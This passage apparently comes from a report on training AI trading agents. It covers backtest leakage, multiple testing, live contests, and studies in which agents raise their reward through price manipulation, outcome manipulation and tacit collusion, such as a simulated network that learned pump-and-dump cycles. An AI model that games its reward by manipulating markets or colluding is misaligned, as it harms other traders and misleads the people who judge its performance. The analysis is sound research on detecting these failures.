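These figures assume that the developer tested one agent, or one pair, chosen in advance. Developers usually test many and keep the best. An agent with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but its measured ratio over one year has a standard error of about 1, so some agents will look good by chance. The table shows the ratio to expect from the luckiest of a group of independent agents without skill:

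| Agents tested | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado turned this into a correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio, in 2014. Instead of comparing the winner with zero, they compare it with the best ratio that luck would be expected to produce:

SR* = s × [(1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

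N is the number of independent trials, s is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With N = 100 and s = 1, SR* is about 2.5. A one-year Sharpe ratio of 3 is three standard errors above zero, but only half a standard error above SR*. The full correction also allows for lopsided returns and extreme days.

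The developer has to know N, the number of independent trials, which is hard to count in reinforcement learning. Twenty saved versions of one model aren't twenty independent trials, because they trade alike. But every training step also selects among a group of answers by their profit, and counting only the finished versions leaves those selections out. A score from a period that played no part in training or selection is easier to interpret, provided the developer uses that period only once.

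Public contests have the same problem. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, and Business Standard reports that at least one model made money in each. The median model was profitable in only two, so a reader who sees only the winners would overestimate how well AI models trade.

### Backtests and what the model already knows

A backtest runs a strategy through past prices, so it can provide a longer record than a live contest. Backtesting a language model is harder because the model may have read about the past it is supposed to predict. Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage, since the answers are in the model's parameters. They call ordinary look-ahead bias in the data a model receives feature leakage.

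*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of what models remember by running five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared two half-years in which the NASDAQ-100's stocks returned nearly the same amount: 13.79% in mid-2021, which the model could have read about, and 13.35% in late 2024, which it could not. In the later period, all five agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

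The introduction to *Profit Mirage* describes the later returns as a "statistical zero", although the agents kept between 28% and 50% of their earlier returns. Two periods with matching index returns can still differ in other ways, such as which stocks led or how sharply prices swung. A six-month Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents' results are far from independent because they all faced the same market. The drop in returns is consistent with either leakage or a change in market conditions.

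A direct test of the models' memory makes leakage more plausible. Li, Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 about 2,000 market facts from January 2022 to June 2023, such as a share's closing price on a given day. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how stocks reacted to events. The researchers also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with random ones, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. The agents may have been relying on memorized history, but an agent that always outputs "buy" would also give the same answers after such changes.

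The last experiment, which is the closest to training on a market score, fine-tuned two small open models on 2020 to 2022 data for stocks in the Dow Jones index. On the first half of 2022, which was part of the training data, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 52% to 72% and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 55% to 77%. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% relative to the level before fine-tuning. This was ordinary supervised training without a profit reward, but a model can raise a reward computed on old prices in the same way, by memorizing them.

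Leakage can occur even without memory of the market. Everesteer, which runs contests for trading agents, hid the names and dates in historical futures data and asked agents to rank contracts by their volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days. When the validation days, used to check a model during development, came from random points in the history, the validation score was more than 0.2 higher than the score on private test periods in 26 of 28 runs, according to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show*. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for one unrelated to the results, so a gap of 0.2 is large.

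Overlapping returns explain much of the difference between validation and private scores. If a training day and a validation day are one trading day apart, their 20-day returns have 19 days in common, so the training data nearly contains the answer. When the validation days came after the training days, the median validation score over 115 runs was 0.009 below the private result. When the instructions also required a gap between the groups of days, no run's validation score was more than 0.049 too high. A 20-day target needs a gap of about 20 trading days to remove the overlap completely.

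### Longer histories and more stocks

Many published results come from very short records. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that two well-known trading agents were tested for six months or less, FinMem on five stocks over six months and TradingAgents on three stocks over three months. They cite Bailey and others, who recommend at least three years of data for daily trading and 10 to 20 years for weekly or monthly trading.

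The first test repeated FinMem's original one over the same dates, from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla. In the repeat, which included commissions, the agent gained 20% with GPT-4o mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both results were much better than holding Tesla, which fell 20%. On Microsoft, the agent did worse than holding the stock with either model.

They then extended the test to 2004–2024 and to stocks chosen by rule, including companies that had since left the stock market. Leaving out failed companies flatters any strategy that buys shares. The table shows the averages for stocks picked at random, 91 in all:

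| Strategy | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.315 |
| ARIMA, a classical statistical forecaster | 6.9% | 0.255 |
| PPO, the best of four reinforcement-learning traders | 3.3% | 0.179 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.094 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.253 |

The four reinforcement-learning traders are small networks, far simpler than a language model, but they are the only ones in the table that learned from a market reward. All four had lower Sharpe ratios than buying and holding. The language-model agents did best on Tesla, where both earned more per year than buying and holding the stock. FinMem's Sharpe ratio there was 0.641, about the same as the 0.630 from buying and holding.

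The language models had probably read about most of those 20 years, which should have helped them, so flaws in the test are unlikely to explain their poor results, though memory may help mainly with famous stocks. Li, Kim and colleagues also found that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. A developer who tested them only in a rising market would have seen only the excess caution, and correcting it by rewarding bolder trades would have made the agents even more aggressive in falling markets.

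Two newer backtests look more favorable. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that eight of the bank's agents beat both a conventional mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds and the bank's own rule-based model of market regimes. The rule-based model is a demanding benchmark because it was built to handle changing conditions. But the result comes from historical simulations, so the test needs to be repeated on dates after the underlying models' training ended.

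McMurray's *Claude has the best sharpe ratio in AI* describes a study that tested 11 model configurations on seven technology stocks from 2021 to 2025. Each configuration ran a team of 12 analyst agents and eight decision-makers, which traded for one week a month. Buying equal amounts of all seven stocks in the same weeks would have earned 3.56% a year. Three of the 11 configurations did better before trading costs, and the best, Gemini, earned 4.65%. That lead of about one percentage point could easily be luck, because it was the largest of 11 results and covered 60 weeks of trading.

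### Live contests

Live trading removes parametric leakage but produces very short records. Alpha Arena's first season ran from October 18 to early November 2025 and gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) notes that they could borrow up to 20 times their stake. At that level, a 5% move against them wipes out the position.

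Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reflects how people read the outcome, as a victory for the two Chinese models over the four American ones. Season 1.5, the set of contests on US technology stocks, began later that November. The first column below gives Sina's figures, and the second comes from balances that Aigazine published shortly after Season 1.5 closed:

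| Model | Season 1 | Season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22.3% | −40.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | −40.6% |
| Grok 4, then Grok 4.20 | −45.3% | +11.4% |
| GPT-5, then GPT-5.1 | −62.7% | −10.9% |

(Sources disagree on some losers' balances. ForkLog, which quotes Nof1's founder, puts GPT-5's loss in the first season at 59%.)

A developer who chose a model by its Season 1 profit would have picked Qwen and then lost about 40% in Season 1.5. The top three in Season 1.5 were Grok, GPT and Gemini, whose earlier versions had finished in the bottom three in Season 1. The newer versions may simply have been better, and the assets and rules had also changed, so this doesn't establish a reversal. Qwen and DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison because the same version of each competed in both seasons, and neither repeated its Season 1 profit.

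Even the models' trading styles were unstable. Qwen made 43 trades in the whole first season and held no position most of the time, but it made about 33 times as many trades in just one of Season 1.5's four contests. Sina reports that small changes in a prompt's wording sharply altered how often models traded, how much they staked and whether they bet on rises or falls. Some of what looks like a model's strategy may therefore come from its instructions.

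Grok 4.20's result is the best evidence of skill in the two seasons. According to ForkLog, it made money in all four contests of Season 1.5, accounting for four of that season's six profitable results. But the contests covered the same two weeks and the same stocks, so if Grok happened to favor the right stocks, it would have profited in all four.

One volatile event can also decide a ranking. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four markets from the betting exchange Kalshi, each lasting between one and a half and three days. A simple rule that buys after unusual falls and sells after unusual rises gained $66.68 on a $1,000 stake in each market, with $64.10 of the gain coming from a single Bitcoin market. An agent running on GPT-4.1 nano lost $64.79 in that Bitcoin market and $110.62 overall, while a program that traded at random lost only $5.13 overall, mostly because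 it traded so little. Training on the Bitcoin market alone would have rewarded betting on reversals, which makes money only while prices keep reversing.

Nof1 plans a longer second season, which hadn't started as of late November 2026. In later experiments, it plans to include simple strategies, such as buying and holding, for comparison. In the long run the company wants to use real markets to train agents, but mistakes there lose real money, and a model can't trade the same day twice. Only recorded prices can give a trading agent as much practice as DeepSeek's R1-Zero had, and using them brings back the danger of leakage. Live markets are therefore better suited to testing a finished agent than to training one.

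### What the remedies remove

The simplest remedy is to subtract the index return from the agent's return. This shows whether the agent beat the market, but it doesn't adjust for the agent's risk. Under GRPO it may not affect training, because GRPO already removes whatever the answers in a group have in common. Suppose an agent gives three answers, picking stocks with betas of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 without any skill, on a day when the index rises 1%. The returns are 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, or −0.5%, 0 and +0.5% after subtracting the index. The advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 in both cases.

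Comparing answers within a group that faces the same day therefore still rewards the riskiest answer whenever the market goes up. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. Suppose the market rises 0.5% on 60% of days and falls 1% on the other 40%. It loses 0.1% a day on average, but the riskiest answer gets an advantage of +1.22 on rising days and −1.22 on falling days, which averages +0.24. Training would therefore push the agent to take more risk in a losing market. Bereket and Leskovec found the same fault in forecasting.

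The developer can fix the example by subtracting beta times the index return instead. All three answers then earn zero, so the agent correctly learns nothing from that day. This corrects for exposure to the market as a whole, but an agent can still profit when small companies or a particular industry are in fashion, and each such exposure needs its own correction. The developer also has to estimate betas from past prices, and betas can change when the market regime changes.

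Better test design can prevent much of the leakage. The forecasting company FutureSearch tests agents on past questions with a research tool that returns no documents from after the simulated date. It found that agents' rankings on past questions tracked their rankings on live ones. This is encouraging, though forecasts are less noisy than profits. Restricting the documents stops feature leakage but not parametric leakage, so the questions also have to postdate the training data. Li, Zeng and colleagues propose having the model write a trading rule as code, then testing the rule on altered inputs. They report a Sharpe ratio 1.4 times that of the best rival on later data. The rule can't draw on the model's memory of prices when it runs, but the model may still remember which kinds of rule used to work.

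Another approach is to keep training the model as market regimes change. Saqur called this "reinforcement learning from market feedback" in 2024 and borrowed the idea from four-legged robots that adjust to unfamiliar ground. For the robots, a teacher network trains in simulation with full information about the terrain, and a student network learns to imitate it using only what the robot's sensors detect. Markets have no reliable simulator and only one history to learn from, so Saqur used a language model's general knowledge in place of the teacher's extra information. The model learned from daily news and price indicators, then kept adjusting to a reward based on how the market moved.

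Saqur reports accuracy more than 15% better than the best earlier language models on one set of stock-movement tests, and better results than GPT-4 on another. Both results measure how well a model predicts the direction of price moves, and *The Losing Winner* later showed that a model can get better at this while earning less.

An agent that keeps learning also needs evidence that the regime has changed before it can adapt. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% and the average drops from +0.05% to −0.05%, the difference takes about 400 trading days, or 19 months, to reach two standard errors. The regime may be over by then. If the agent gives recent days more weight to react sooner, it will also react to noise. Changes in volatility are much easier to detect. If the standard deviation doubles from 1% to 2%, ten days are usually enough. The agent can therefore reduce its bets in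 a turbulent market long before it can tell whether the average return has changed.

Testing across several market regimes, as Li, Kim and colleagues did, exposes agents that profit only when prices rise. But 20 years contain few distinct regimes, and the next one may resemble none of them. If an unskilled agent has an even chance of profit in each regime, it will profit in all three regimes of a test one time in eight, so about 12 of 100 such agents would pass. Replaying past prices also can't show how other traders would have responded to the agent, a limitation that Arora and Malpani acknowledge in their simulator.

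## Can an agent raise its score by moving the price?

In a live market, other traders respond to the agent, and its own orders change the price. An agent can use this to raise its score without forecasting or investing better. It can trade to shift the price that determines its score (price manipulation). It can influence the event a contract is about so that its bet or forecast comes true (outcome manipulation). Or it can settle into a way of trading that keeps profits high for itself and its rivals without an agreement between them (tacit collusion).

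The main danger is price manipulation for a price reward and outcome manipulation for an outcome reward. A profit reward is vulnerable to all three.

### What it costs to shift a price

Suppose a yes-or-no market uses the LMSR formula with a depth of b = 100, and Yes stands at 50%. An agent that wants to raise it to 80% has to buy about 139 shares, which cost 100 · log(0.5/0.2), or about $92. The shares pay $139 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the true chance is 50%, the agent collects $69 on average and so loses about $22. In general, an agent that moves a correct price p to x loses, on average,

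b · [ p · log(p/x) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − x)) ]

The agent needs $92 to distort the price, but the distortion costs it $22. If a price of 80% is worth more than $22 to the agent for some other reason, the distortion is rational.

| Yes moved from 50% to | Money needed, b = 100 | Average loss, b = 100 | Average loss, b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $11 | $0.50 | $5 |
| 60% | $22 | $2 | $20 |
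| 80% | $92 | $22 | $223 |
| 95% | $230 | $83 | $830 |

Both amounts grow in proportion to b. For modest price moves, the average loss also grows with the square of the distance moved, so small distortions lead to very little loss.

An agent whose reward depends on the current price has no reason to spend even 50 cents moving it, because it can state that price as its forecast. It does have a reason if it commits to a forecast and the developer reads the price later. Suppose the agent said 80%. If the price is still 50%, its score under the squared rule is −0.09, but if it pushes the price to 80%, it gets the maximum score of 0. If the developer leaves trading losses out of the reward, any money lost on the push does not lower the agent's reward in training.

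A profit reward can create the same incentive if the developer values the agent's shares at the latest price. After the purchase, 139 shares at 80 cents each appear to be worth $111, a paper profit of $19 on a position that will lose $22 on average. If the agent sold the shares straight back to the market maker, it would receive exactly the $92 it paid. The developer can remove the paper profit by valuing the shares at what the agent would receive for selling them.

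### Whether manipulation attracts its own correction

Other traders gain, on average, what the manipulator loses. A trader who knows that the true chance is 50% can spend $47 on No shares, pushing the price back from 80% to 50%, and expect to earn the $22 that the manipulator loses. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that a manipulator can therefore make prices more accurate by making it more profitable to be informed.

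They adapted a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. One trader knows what an asset is worth, noise traders place random orders, and a market maker who sees only the total sets the price. The informed trader's orders are hidden among the random ones, and its average profit is

½ · σᵤ · σᵥ

where σᵤ is the typical size of the random orders and σᵥ is the uncertainty about the asset's value. Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. They can allow for the target they expect, so the predictable part of the push has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part acts like extra noise. If it doubles σᵤ, it doubles the profit from being informed, so traders put more effort into finding out the truth and the price improves.

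This works only if enough informed traders have enough money. An earlier version, Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they take any bet with a positive average profit, whatever the risk. Real traders run out of money. In the example above, a trader with $10 could lower the price only from 80% to 72%, and it would take five such traders to undo the push. They would share an expected profit of $22, which would fund little research.

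Traders must also suspect that someone is manipulating the price. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog, predicts that a real-money market will become more accurate as more rich manipulators are known to have an interest in it, "if most anyone can play". Neither condition holds when an agent pushes an obscure price during training, because few people trade in that market and nobody knows what the agent is trying to do.

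Laboratory evidence is mixed. The blog post counts two experiments as confirming the theory. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues had outsiders forecast an asset's value from market prices alone, and gave some traders a stake in those forecasts. The prices significantly improved the outsiders' forecasts in the ordinary markets, and the traders with a stake tried to manipulate the prices. But Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded traders whose only aim was manipulation could destroy a market's ability to pool information and mislead people who relied on its prices.

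AI traders may be less likely to correct a false price. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running the same model may share their mistakes. If most of the other traders are copies of the manipulating agent, they may find its false price as convincing as it does.

### A field experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how well real traders correct a false price. They used 817 markets on Manifold, where users bet with play money that they could turn into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. They randomly assigned each market to have its price raised by 5 percentage points, lowered by 5, or left alone, and made each change with a single bet. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

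The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the two pushed groups. Complete correction would have closed it.

| Time after the bet | Remaining gap | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already settled, so the bets could no longer affect their prices. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points, or 41% corrected. Prices drift for many reasons in two months. The 5.6 points could plausibly be anything from 3 to 8.

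Some kinds of market recovered much better than others. This table shows the share corrected after one week:

| Characteristic of the market | Markets with it | Markets without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median trading volume | 31% | 19% |
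| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference for recent trading passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't assign these characteristics at random, so something else about busy markets may explain their recovery. Still, the pattern fits their model, in which correction depends on how many people trade and on whether they have opinions of their own. Each trader's belief is a mixture:

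belief = λ · market price + (1 − λ) · own estimate

The more weight λ the traders give to the price, the longer a false price lasts. In the simulations, traders with λ = 1 do not correct it at all. A price reward trains an agent toward λ = 1, so in a market full of agents trained this way, nobody would correct a false price.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The resulting gap narrowed but remained on all six days they recorded. Among markets with recent trading, 43% of the gap disappeared, compared with 51% in the play-money version, so real money didn't obviously help correct the prices.

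The results apply most directly to small markets. The main experiment excluded markets where a 5-point move would have cost more than the equivalent of $2, which is about a fifth of what the same move costs under LMSR at b = 100. Rasooly and Rozzi describe an older experiment at racetracks in which the effect of test bets vanished within about 20 minutes, though the experimenter also canceled the bets after about 12. Very large markets have more traders to correct a false price, but correcting it takes more money, and traders may think an expensive bet is better informed. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a determined manipulator, who could bet repeatedly, to do better than they did.

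A single bet could be enough to raise the score of an agent graded on next week's price. If the bet moved the price by 5 points in a market like these, almost 4 points of that move would remain when the developer reads the price.

### An agent that learned to manipulate

Rasooly and Rozzi set out to move prices. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes a simulated agent that learned to move them while being trained to make a profit. The market had one stock, 20,000 small traders who tended to buy after price rises, and one large investor controlled by a small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the network and kept the versions with the highest returns over 2,000 trading days.

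The network learned to build up a holding, push the price higher and then sell, and it repeated this cycle about nine times. It returned 37.7% on average over 20 runs and 51% in the best one, with an average realized trading profit of about 44%. Buying and holding lost 33.4%, and three simple trading rules lost between 0.6% and 3.9%. The same pattern appeared when Zhou and colleagues rewarded only the final return, without a bonus for completing cycles. Over 2,000 trading days, or about eight years, the average return is only 4% a year, but honest strategies in this market earned nothing.

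The title refers to how orders move the price. Under square-root impact, the price changes by

λ · √(D/V)

where D is the size of the net order, V is the normal daily volume and λ is a constant. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Under linear impact, it would move the price four times as far. Zhou and colleagues reduced their market to a pair of equations, with a fixed rule in place of the trained network, and found that self-sustaining cycles occurred under square-root impact but not under linear impact.

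The equations show whether the cycles keep repeating, but not whether manipulation makes money, so manipulation may be profitable even without square-root impact. In the full simulation, networks with too little capital to sustain the cycles still found profitable strategies. A developer therefore can't make a simulated market safe just by choosing linear impact. In an LMSR market, an agent that buys shares and then sells them recovers exactly what it spent if nobody else trades in between, so any profit from such a round trip has to come from other traders who react to the false price.

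The simulation's square-root rule is fairly realistic, since researchers have observed it for large orders in real markets. The small traders are much less realistic, because they never learn that rising prices keep collapsing. The manipulation also made prices slightly more predictable, which a competing investor could exploit, but the simulation has no competitors. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding competing institutions and traders who adapt next. Until someone does, the result mainly applies to training, where an agent rewarded for profit in a simulator with gullible traders can learn manipulation without anyone intending it.

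### Changing what the contract pays on

An agent rewarded on outcomes can't change a result by trading in the contract, but it may be able to change it in other ways. Suppose an agent would normally put an event at 60%, which gives it an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If it can make the event certain, it can answer 100% and have a Brier loss of zero. Training on questions that have already settled removes this danger, but a live agent with money or online accounts may have some influence over the events it forecasts.

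*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) presents evidence that traders moved Bitcoin's price to win bets on it. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who holds the contract can gain by moving Bitcoin's price for a few seconds at the end of the window. After the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The rise was about 3.9 times as large when the contract traded near 50 cents as in other windows. Part of the price change then reversed within ten seconds, which wouldn't happen if the orders reflected real news about Bitcoin.

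Dai and colleagues classed a window as manipulated if its late order flow was among the most unusual 10%. In ordinary windows, a side priced at a 90% or higher chance of winning lost 1% of the time. In manipulated windows, such a side lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it. They estimate that 821 accounts made $8.2 million from these windows in two months, and that ordinary users lost $7.6 million. Hedging is an unlikely explanation for the late orders, because a contract that is almost certain to pay leaves little risk to hedge.

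The profit estimate needs some caution because Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators as accounts that gained in those windows, which makes the group's profit there positive by construction. It is more telling that the same accounts only broke even in the other windows. The accounts are pseudonymous, so we can't tell whether people or AI agents ran them, but the incentive is the same for both.

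This contradicts Hanson and Oprea's optimism, but the conditions were different. Their manipulator loses money to informed traders, whereas the traders who moved Bitcoin's price could recover the cost from their winning contracts. Five minutes also leaves better-informed traders little time to counter the push. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, late order flow rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price.

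In August, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, and it soon averaged over the final 60 seconds. With that window, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The late surge in orders largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer decided outcomes. A group of 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. But these accounts were picked for their past gains and would probably have done worse anyway, so the change in order flow is better evidence that averaging worked.

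### Collusion without communication

Agents can also move prices together without trying to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 34054) simulates two speculators who both know what an asset is worth. Both earn more if both hold back, because trading heavily on that knowledge moves the price against them. But each could then gain at the other's expense by trading harder.

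Each speculator was a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of how well each order size has paid in each situation. After a trade, it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · (profit + ρ · best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns (0.01 in the main runs) and ρ sets how much it values later profits (0.95). The programs couldn't communicate. On an index where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, they reached about 0.75 when random trading was light, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

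In those quiet markets, the programs traded cautiously as long as prices moved moderately. After a large price move, they traded aggressively for about two periods, which wiped out the gain from trading less cautiously than the others. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the programs, the index fell to zero.

In noisy markets, collusion came from faulty learning, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If a large order coincided with bad luck, the program gave it a very low value and rarely tried it again, whereas good luck led the program to repeat the order until its inflated value came down. Both speculators therefore tended to stop placing large orders, and both profited from this caution. With either form of collusion, prices contained less information. Collusion therefore raises rewards based on profit while making the market a worse source of rewards based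 on price.

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". The objection is fair and would matter in a prosecution, but it matters less to a developer, who would be rewarding extra profit that doesn't come from extra skill.

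The programs would be far too slow to learn this in a real market. They needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy, which would take between 3 and 8,500 years at one trade per second during New York trading hours. But Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets first, so an agent could learn the behavior before it enters a real one. Whether it would then keep the behavior depends on what happens when a rival trades differently.

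### Enforced cartels and mere habits

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether an agent punishes a rival for undercutting it. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared its rival's next move with the rival's move in the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that enforces the cartel responds with price cuts that make the deviation unprofitable, while a rival that is following a habit carries on as before.

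They tested Q-learning programs and small language models trained with GRPO, in a trading market based on Kyle's model and in a market where two firms set prices. In the table, a profit index of 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel:

| Agent | Profit index | Rival's response to a forced deviation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, setting prices | 0.86 | cuts by 1.3 times as much | enforced |
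| Q-learning, trading | 0.46 | none | faulty learning |
| Qwen3-0.6B trained against its own copies, trading | 1.23 | none | habit |
| Qwen3-0.6B trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | none | high prices, but not enforced |
| Qwen3-0.6B trained against a rival that undercuts it | 0.96 | matches the cut | enforced in 4 of 9 runs |

The last two agents earn the same profit against their own copies, but only the one trained against an undercutting rival responds when a partner stops cooperating. A developer couldn't detect this difference from profits alone. The agents' written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to their behavior, since most of the untrained language models that mentioned price wars never started one. A process check that relied on stated reasoning could therefore report a cartel that doesn't exist.

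The Qwen3-0.6B traders had learned to order exactly the asset's value, whatever their rival did, and a trader with no rival learned the same rule. For two such traders in the market used for the table, Tran and Yu's formula gives a collusion index of about 1.2, based on how hard they trade and not on their profits. In a market with half as much random trading, the same rule would give −1.7, which means they would trade much harder than they would under competition. A high index can therefore result from the market's size rather than from collusion.

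Tran and Yu's trading results do not refute Dou and colleagues' findings. In Dou and colleagues' earlier simulation, enforced collusion required many investors who respond to the price but not to news, and Tran and Yu's trading market has none. Without such investors, Dou and colleagues also found only collusion through faulty learning.

The distinction suggests how far each kind would carry over to real markets. When one of the Q-learning traders in the table deviated, it gained 23% of a normal period's profit, and the others did not retaliate. A real competitor that tried larger orders would discover this quickly, so an unenforced habit should last only while every trader shares it, which is most likely when they all run the same model. An enforced cartel could survive a rival's experiments, but the training runs that produced one involved price-setting firms, and the language models punished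 only weakly, and only after large price cuts.

Whether agents collude also depends on the information they receive. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that language-model sellers could keep prices high against copies of themselves if they set one price per period after reading the full price history, including their rival's prices. Sellers that chose a spread of prices at intervals, based on a summary of their own past profits, moved toward competitive prices. Dou and colleagues' speculators, which were traders rather than sellers, also stopped colluding in quiet markets once they could no longer see the previous price. An agent that competes honestly in one set-up may therefore collude in another, so a developer has to test it with the information and rivals it will actually have.

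## Does the price measure quality or attention?

A price can be wrong even without manipulation or collusion, because it reflects only what traders have looked at. If too few people look, the market is thin and the price goes stale. Too much attention at once can bring in enough buying to lift the price above what most people think the asset is worth.

### Too few traders, or too many

Suppose Yes trades at 40 cents in a small prediction market, and a court ruling then raises the true chance to 70%. A trader who reads the ruling can profit by buying Yes until the price reaches 70 cents. Under the LMSR formula with b = 10, the expected profit is only $1.84, so few people would spend an hour finding and reading the ruling. With b = 100, the expected profit would be $18.

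A reward based on the market price penalizes an agent for using relevant information that traders haven't read, because a forecast of 70% then scores worse than repeating the stale price of 40%. A reward based on the outcome would favor the better forecast.

Too much attention has the opposite effect where people can buy easily but can't bet on a fall. Suppose a company has 100 shares and nobody may own more than one. People's estimates of a share's worth follow a bell curve with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $20. The shares go to the 100 people with the highest estimates, so the price settles near the hundredth-highest estimate:

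| People who look at the company | Price |
|---|---|
| 110 | $73 |
| 200 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $126 |
| 10,000 | $147 |

The average opinion is $100 in every row. A larger audience contains more enthusiasts, and the skeptics have no shares to sell. The economist Edward Miller made this argument in 1977.

In a prediction market, skeptics can buy No, so attention alone is less likely to inflate the price, and a stale price is the greater danger. Crowd attention can more easily distort the reward when an agent is paid by profit on shares or tokens. The same is true when an agent is rewarded for sales, since people who never noticed a product haven't rejected it by not buying it.

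### Buying what is in the news

Barber and Odean (*All That Glitters*, 2008) tested whether ordinary investors buy stocks that get their attention. Buyers can choose from thousands of stocks, but sellers usually choose from the few they already own. The median household in the main sample held 2.6 stocks, and only 0.29% of positions were short positions. Attention should therefore affect purchases more than sales.

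They used the trades of 66,465 households at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. Each day they sorted stocks by trading volume relative to the past year's average, and calculated the imbalance between purchases and sales:

(purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales)

These households made about 41 purchases for every 59 sales of the tenth of stocks with the lowest relative volume (an imbalance of −18.15%), and about 65 purchases for every 35 sales of the twentieth with the highest (+29.50%). Across all their trades, the imbalance was about +10%. They also bought the previous day's worst performers nearly twice as often as they sold them, so the attention did not have to be favorable.

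Professional managers did the reverse. Those who look for underpriced companies had an imbalance of +34.57% in the quietest stocks and +4.83% in the busiest, because somebody has to sell what households buy and because professionals search more systematically.

These figures describe only who buys. *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2010) measured how attention affects prices, using Google searches for ticker symbols, such as AAPL for Apple. The sample covered the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American companies, from 2004 to 2008. The paper defined a jump in attention as the log of a week's search volume minus the log of the median over the previous eight weeks.

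A jump of one standard deviation in searches for a stock predicted an extra return of 0.187% in the following week and 0.149% in the week after. The effect then faded, and the stock lost 0.289% relative to similar stocks over weeks 5 to 52. If the searches had reflected good news about the company, the gain should have lasted. Searches for the company's main product, which ought to reflect such news sooner, did not explain the gain either.

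The evidence is weaker for the reversal than for the rise. The reversal's t-statistic is 1.69, below the usual standard of 2, though the reversal was significant among the smaller half of the companies. The initial rise appeared only in that half.

The effect was larger for new listings. Among 185 companies going public, those with a large jump in searches the week before gained 16.98% on their first day, compared with 10.90% for the rest. But that return is measured from the offering price, and an agent that can buy only after trading opens would not get that price.

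### A reward that arrives before the reversal

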